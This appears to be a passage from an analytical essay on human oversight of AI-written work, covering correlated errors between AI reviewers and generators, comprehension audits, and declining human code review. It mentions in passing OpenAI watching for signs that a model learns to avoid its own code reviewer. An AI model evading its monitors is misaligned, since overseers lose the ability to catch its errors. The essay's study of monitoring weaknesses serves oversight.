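Suppose an AI reviewer screens the brokerage's 10,000 advertisements and sends 200 to the manager, who reads them, removes those that make false promises and signs for the campaign. The manager has individually approved the ones that remain of the 200. For the other 9,800, the manager has approved a rule to run whatever this reviewer lets through. An honest statement would be: "I read the 200 advertisements that the reviewer flagged. I authorise the other 9,800 based on a test in which it missed about one false promise in ten."

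That can be a real approval of the screening procedure, but only if the manager knows what the reviewer looks for, how the firm tested it and who chose the threshold for flagging an advertisement. If the manager knows only that "AI checked them", the approval of the procedure is weak. In either case, it does not extend to a false promise among the 9,800, just as approving a generator does not mean approving everything it makes.

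The figures from Jain and colleagues imply that the AI was wrong about roughly 125 of the 1,638 sentences that no person checked. In the most accurate arrangement, those 125 were about three-quarters of all the remaining errors. Better assistance for the people judging the other 280 sentences could not have corrected any of those errors.

### When the reviewer shares the generator's mistakes

A reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the system it checks. Suppose five of the brokerage's ten false promises are slips, such as "guaranteed 8%", that the language model would recognise on a second reading. The other five come from a misunderstanding. The model treats "protected" as a harmless synonym for "diversified", so it sees nothing wrong with "your money is protected". A reviewer built on the same model might catch 90% of the slips but only 10% of the misunderstandings:

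5 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.1 = 5

Half of the false promises would be among the 9,800. The firm might not expect this if its staff had written the test examples, because people tend to think of obvious slips. The reviewer would catch 90% of those in the test, so the firm would expect it to miss only one false promise. Testing the reviewer on mistakes the generator has made would give a better estimate.

OpenAI has seen a result that fits this pattern. Its code reviewer, which uses the same underlying model as its code generator, found a larger share of known bugs in human-written code than in code from Codex. Codex's bugs may be harder to find, and Trębacz and colleagues judged from other measures that the reviewer was similarly effective on both. They continue to watch for signs that the model is learning to avoid its own checks.

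Adding another reviewer helps less if the two tend to miss the same things. If each misses a share q of bad advertisements, and the correlation between their misses is r, the share that both miss is

q² + r × q × (1 − q)

With q at 10%:

| Correlation between their misses | Bad advertisements that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

A second AI reviewer from a different company may still make the same errors as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more alike when the models were accurate or came from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that AI judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. The two papers used different tasks and measures, so another provider may help with some kinds of review and not others. A different kind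 of AI judge may not help. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of another kind of grading model. Some of these "errors" may reflect disagreement among the human graders, and such disagreement would also make it hard to decide what counts as misleading.

Asking the reviewer to explain itself or answer a reworded question will expose some mistakes, because its answers may conflict. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that shared, consistent errors produce no contradictions. The brokerage therefore needs some checks that fail in different ways from the reviewer. Ordinary software can compare every figure with the fund's published returns, and a person can read a random sample of the 9,800. A sample of 300 would have only about a 14% chance of including any of the five false promises,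 so it would help assess the reviewer's general quality but would probably miss those promises.

### Does approval require understanding?

All these methods try to get good decisions from people who see only part of the work. By contrast, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) that "approval of AI-written output without comprehension is meaningless". They propose that independent auditors question the people responsible for AI-written work to find out whether they understand it. The proposal is for leading AI companies, where AI now writes most of the code.

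Auditors would work inside the company and choose which contributions to examine. A contribution is a meaningful piece of work with people accountable for it, such as an experiment or a new set of training data, and may contain hundreds of code changes. Auditors could pick contributions that are important or seem to have had little human review, and would choose others at random. They would give the team too little notice to start learning work it should already have understood.

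The meeting resembles the oral examination for a doctorate and lasts up to about 90 minutes. Team members can use software, including AI, to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They must show what they understood when they approved the work, not what they have learned since. The proposal sets three depths of understanding, which could be adapted for advertising:

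| Depth | In AI research | A possible equivalent at the brokerage |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the software behaves, and why the team made its main choices | The templates, data sources and limits, and what happens when a check fails |
| Familiarity | The main findings and how the team analysed them | Test results, error rates and complaints |
| Limited | The inner workings of a trained model | Why the language model preferred "guaranteed" to "steady" |

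At least one person must be able to answer on each important aspect, but no single person has to know everything. If the team fails, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution until the team closes the gap and the auditors confirm it. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's authority to release anything. The company could not discipline individuals for failing, since that would encourage them to hide what they don't know.

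An audit tests whether people understand their work, not whether the work is correct. A team that explained its work perfectly would pass even if it had made a poor scientific judgement, though the auditors would note it. Similarly, the brokerage's manager could explain the whole advertising system and still have missed ten false promises.

### Are people reading less of the code?

Bodkin and colleagues argue that human attention is falling behind the volume of code. They studied public software projects from 224 organisations that work on AI, comparing early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. The typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the later period. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their 2024 level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the rest.

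The rate could have fallen without reviewers becoming careless. If they made the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code, the rate would fall to 35% of its earlier level. That would still support the concern about volume, because reviewers would be spreading the same attention over more work. But comments measure understanding only indirectly, since a reviewer may understand a change and have nothing to say.

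The share of changes that got any human review fell less clearly. It stayed near 80% for changes with no sign of AI use. For changes with signs of it, the share was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. The accounts that submitted the most changes, usually with automated tools, got the least human review. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and less than 30% later, though the later figure was about 40% when counting only projects active throughout.

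### Is scalable oversight already in use?

Bodkin and colleagues also say that nobody has documented a leading AI company using scalable oversight in production. The companies' own publications contradict this if AI critique counts as scalable oversight, which it usually does. OpenAI's AI reviewer was reading every internal code change in 2025, and Trębacz called it "scalable oversight in practice". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes an automated reviewer that reads proposed changes before they are merged into the company's code.

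The claim is more defensible for debate, which neither company describes using in these documents. It could also be defended under the 2016 definition, which concerns how people train a model, because the two reviewers check finished code. But the reviewers are plainly meant to help people cover more code with limited attention.

Having these tools does not ensure that people understand what they approve. Anthropic estimated that its reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. The company's engineers had written that code, and the reviewer could catch a smaller share of bugs in code written by Claude if it shares Claude's blind spots. Some tools also replace human review instead of assisting it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a separate AI agent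 that approves or refuses a coding agent's riskier actions in the user's place.

### The cost of understanding, and what organisations already do

Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits at a leading AI company. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of 22 audits over three months. If one contribution in ten would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.90

They estimate about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the auditors' initial training. That is about 52 hours per audit, which seems like little time for an AI company that may spend months building on one flawed experiment. For the brokerage, 52 hours is more than 60% of the time needed to read all 10,000 advertisements, and nobody would have read them. An audit would make sense only if the firm used the same system for many campaigns.

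A common reply is that organisations already depend on work that no single person understands. Nobody at an aircraft manufacturer could explain every part of an airliner, but some engineer understands the brakes and another understands the engines. Comprehension audits allow for this by testing whether the team understands the work collectively. However, AI-written code may have parts that nobody has ever understood, and dividing responsibility among more people does not help with those.

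The reply is stronger when it rests on testing. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before John Vane explained in 1971 how it worked, because long experience had shown what it did. Similarly, a firm can reasonably rely on an AI reviewer whose inner workings nobody can explain, if it has tested the reviewer on realistic cases and keeps checking the results. Bodkin and colleagues accept part of this, since they don't ask anyone to explain the inside of a trained model. But somebody must understand the tests well enough to know what they leave out. For example, a manager who relies on a reviewer because it caught 90% of the false promises in a test should know whether staff or the generator wrote those promises.

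Collective understanding can also have gaps where one person's knowledge ends and another's begins. At the brokerage, one employee may know the data file, another the templates and a third the AI reviewer. Each could answer every question about their own part, yet all three may be unaware that the reviewer checks each headline separately and never checks the finished advertisement. An auditor could find that gap by asking them to trace a single advertisement from the data file to the customer's screen.
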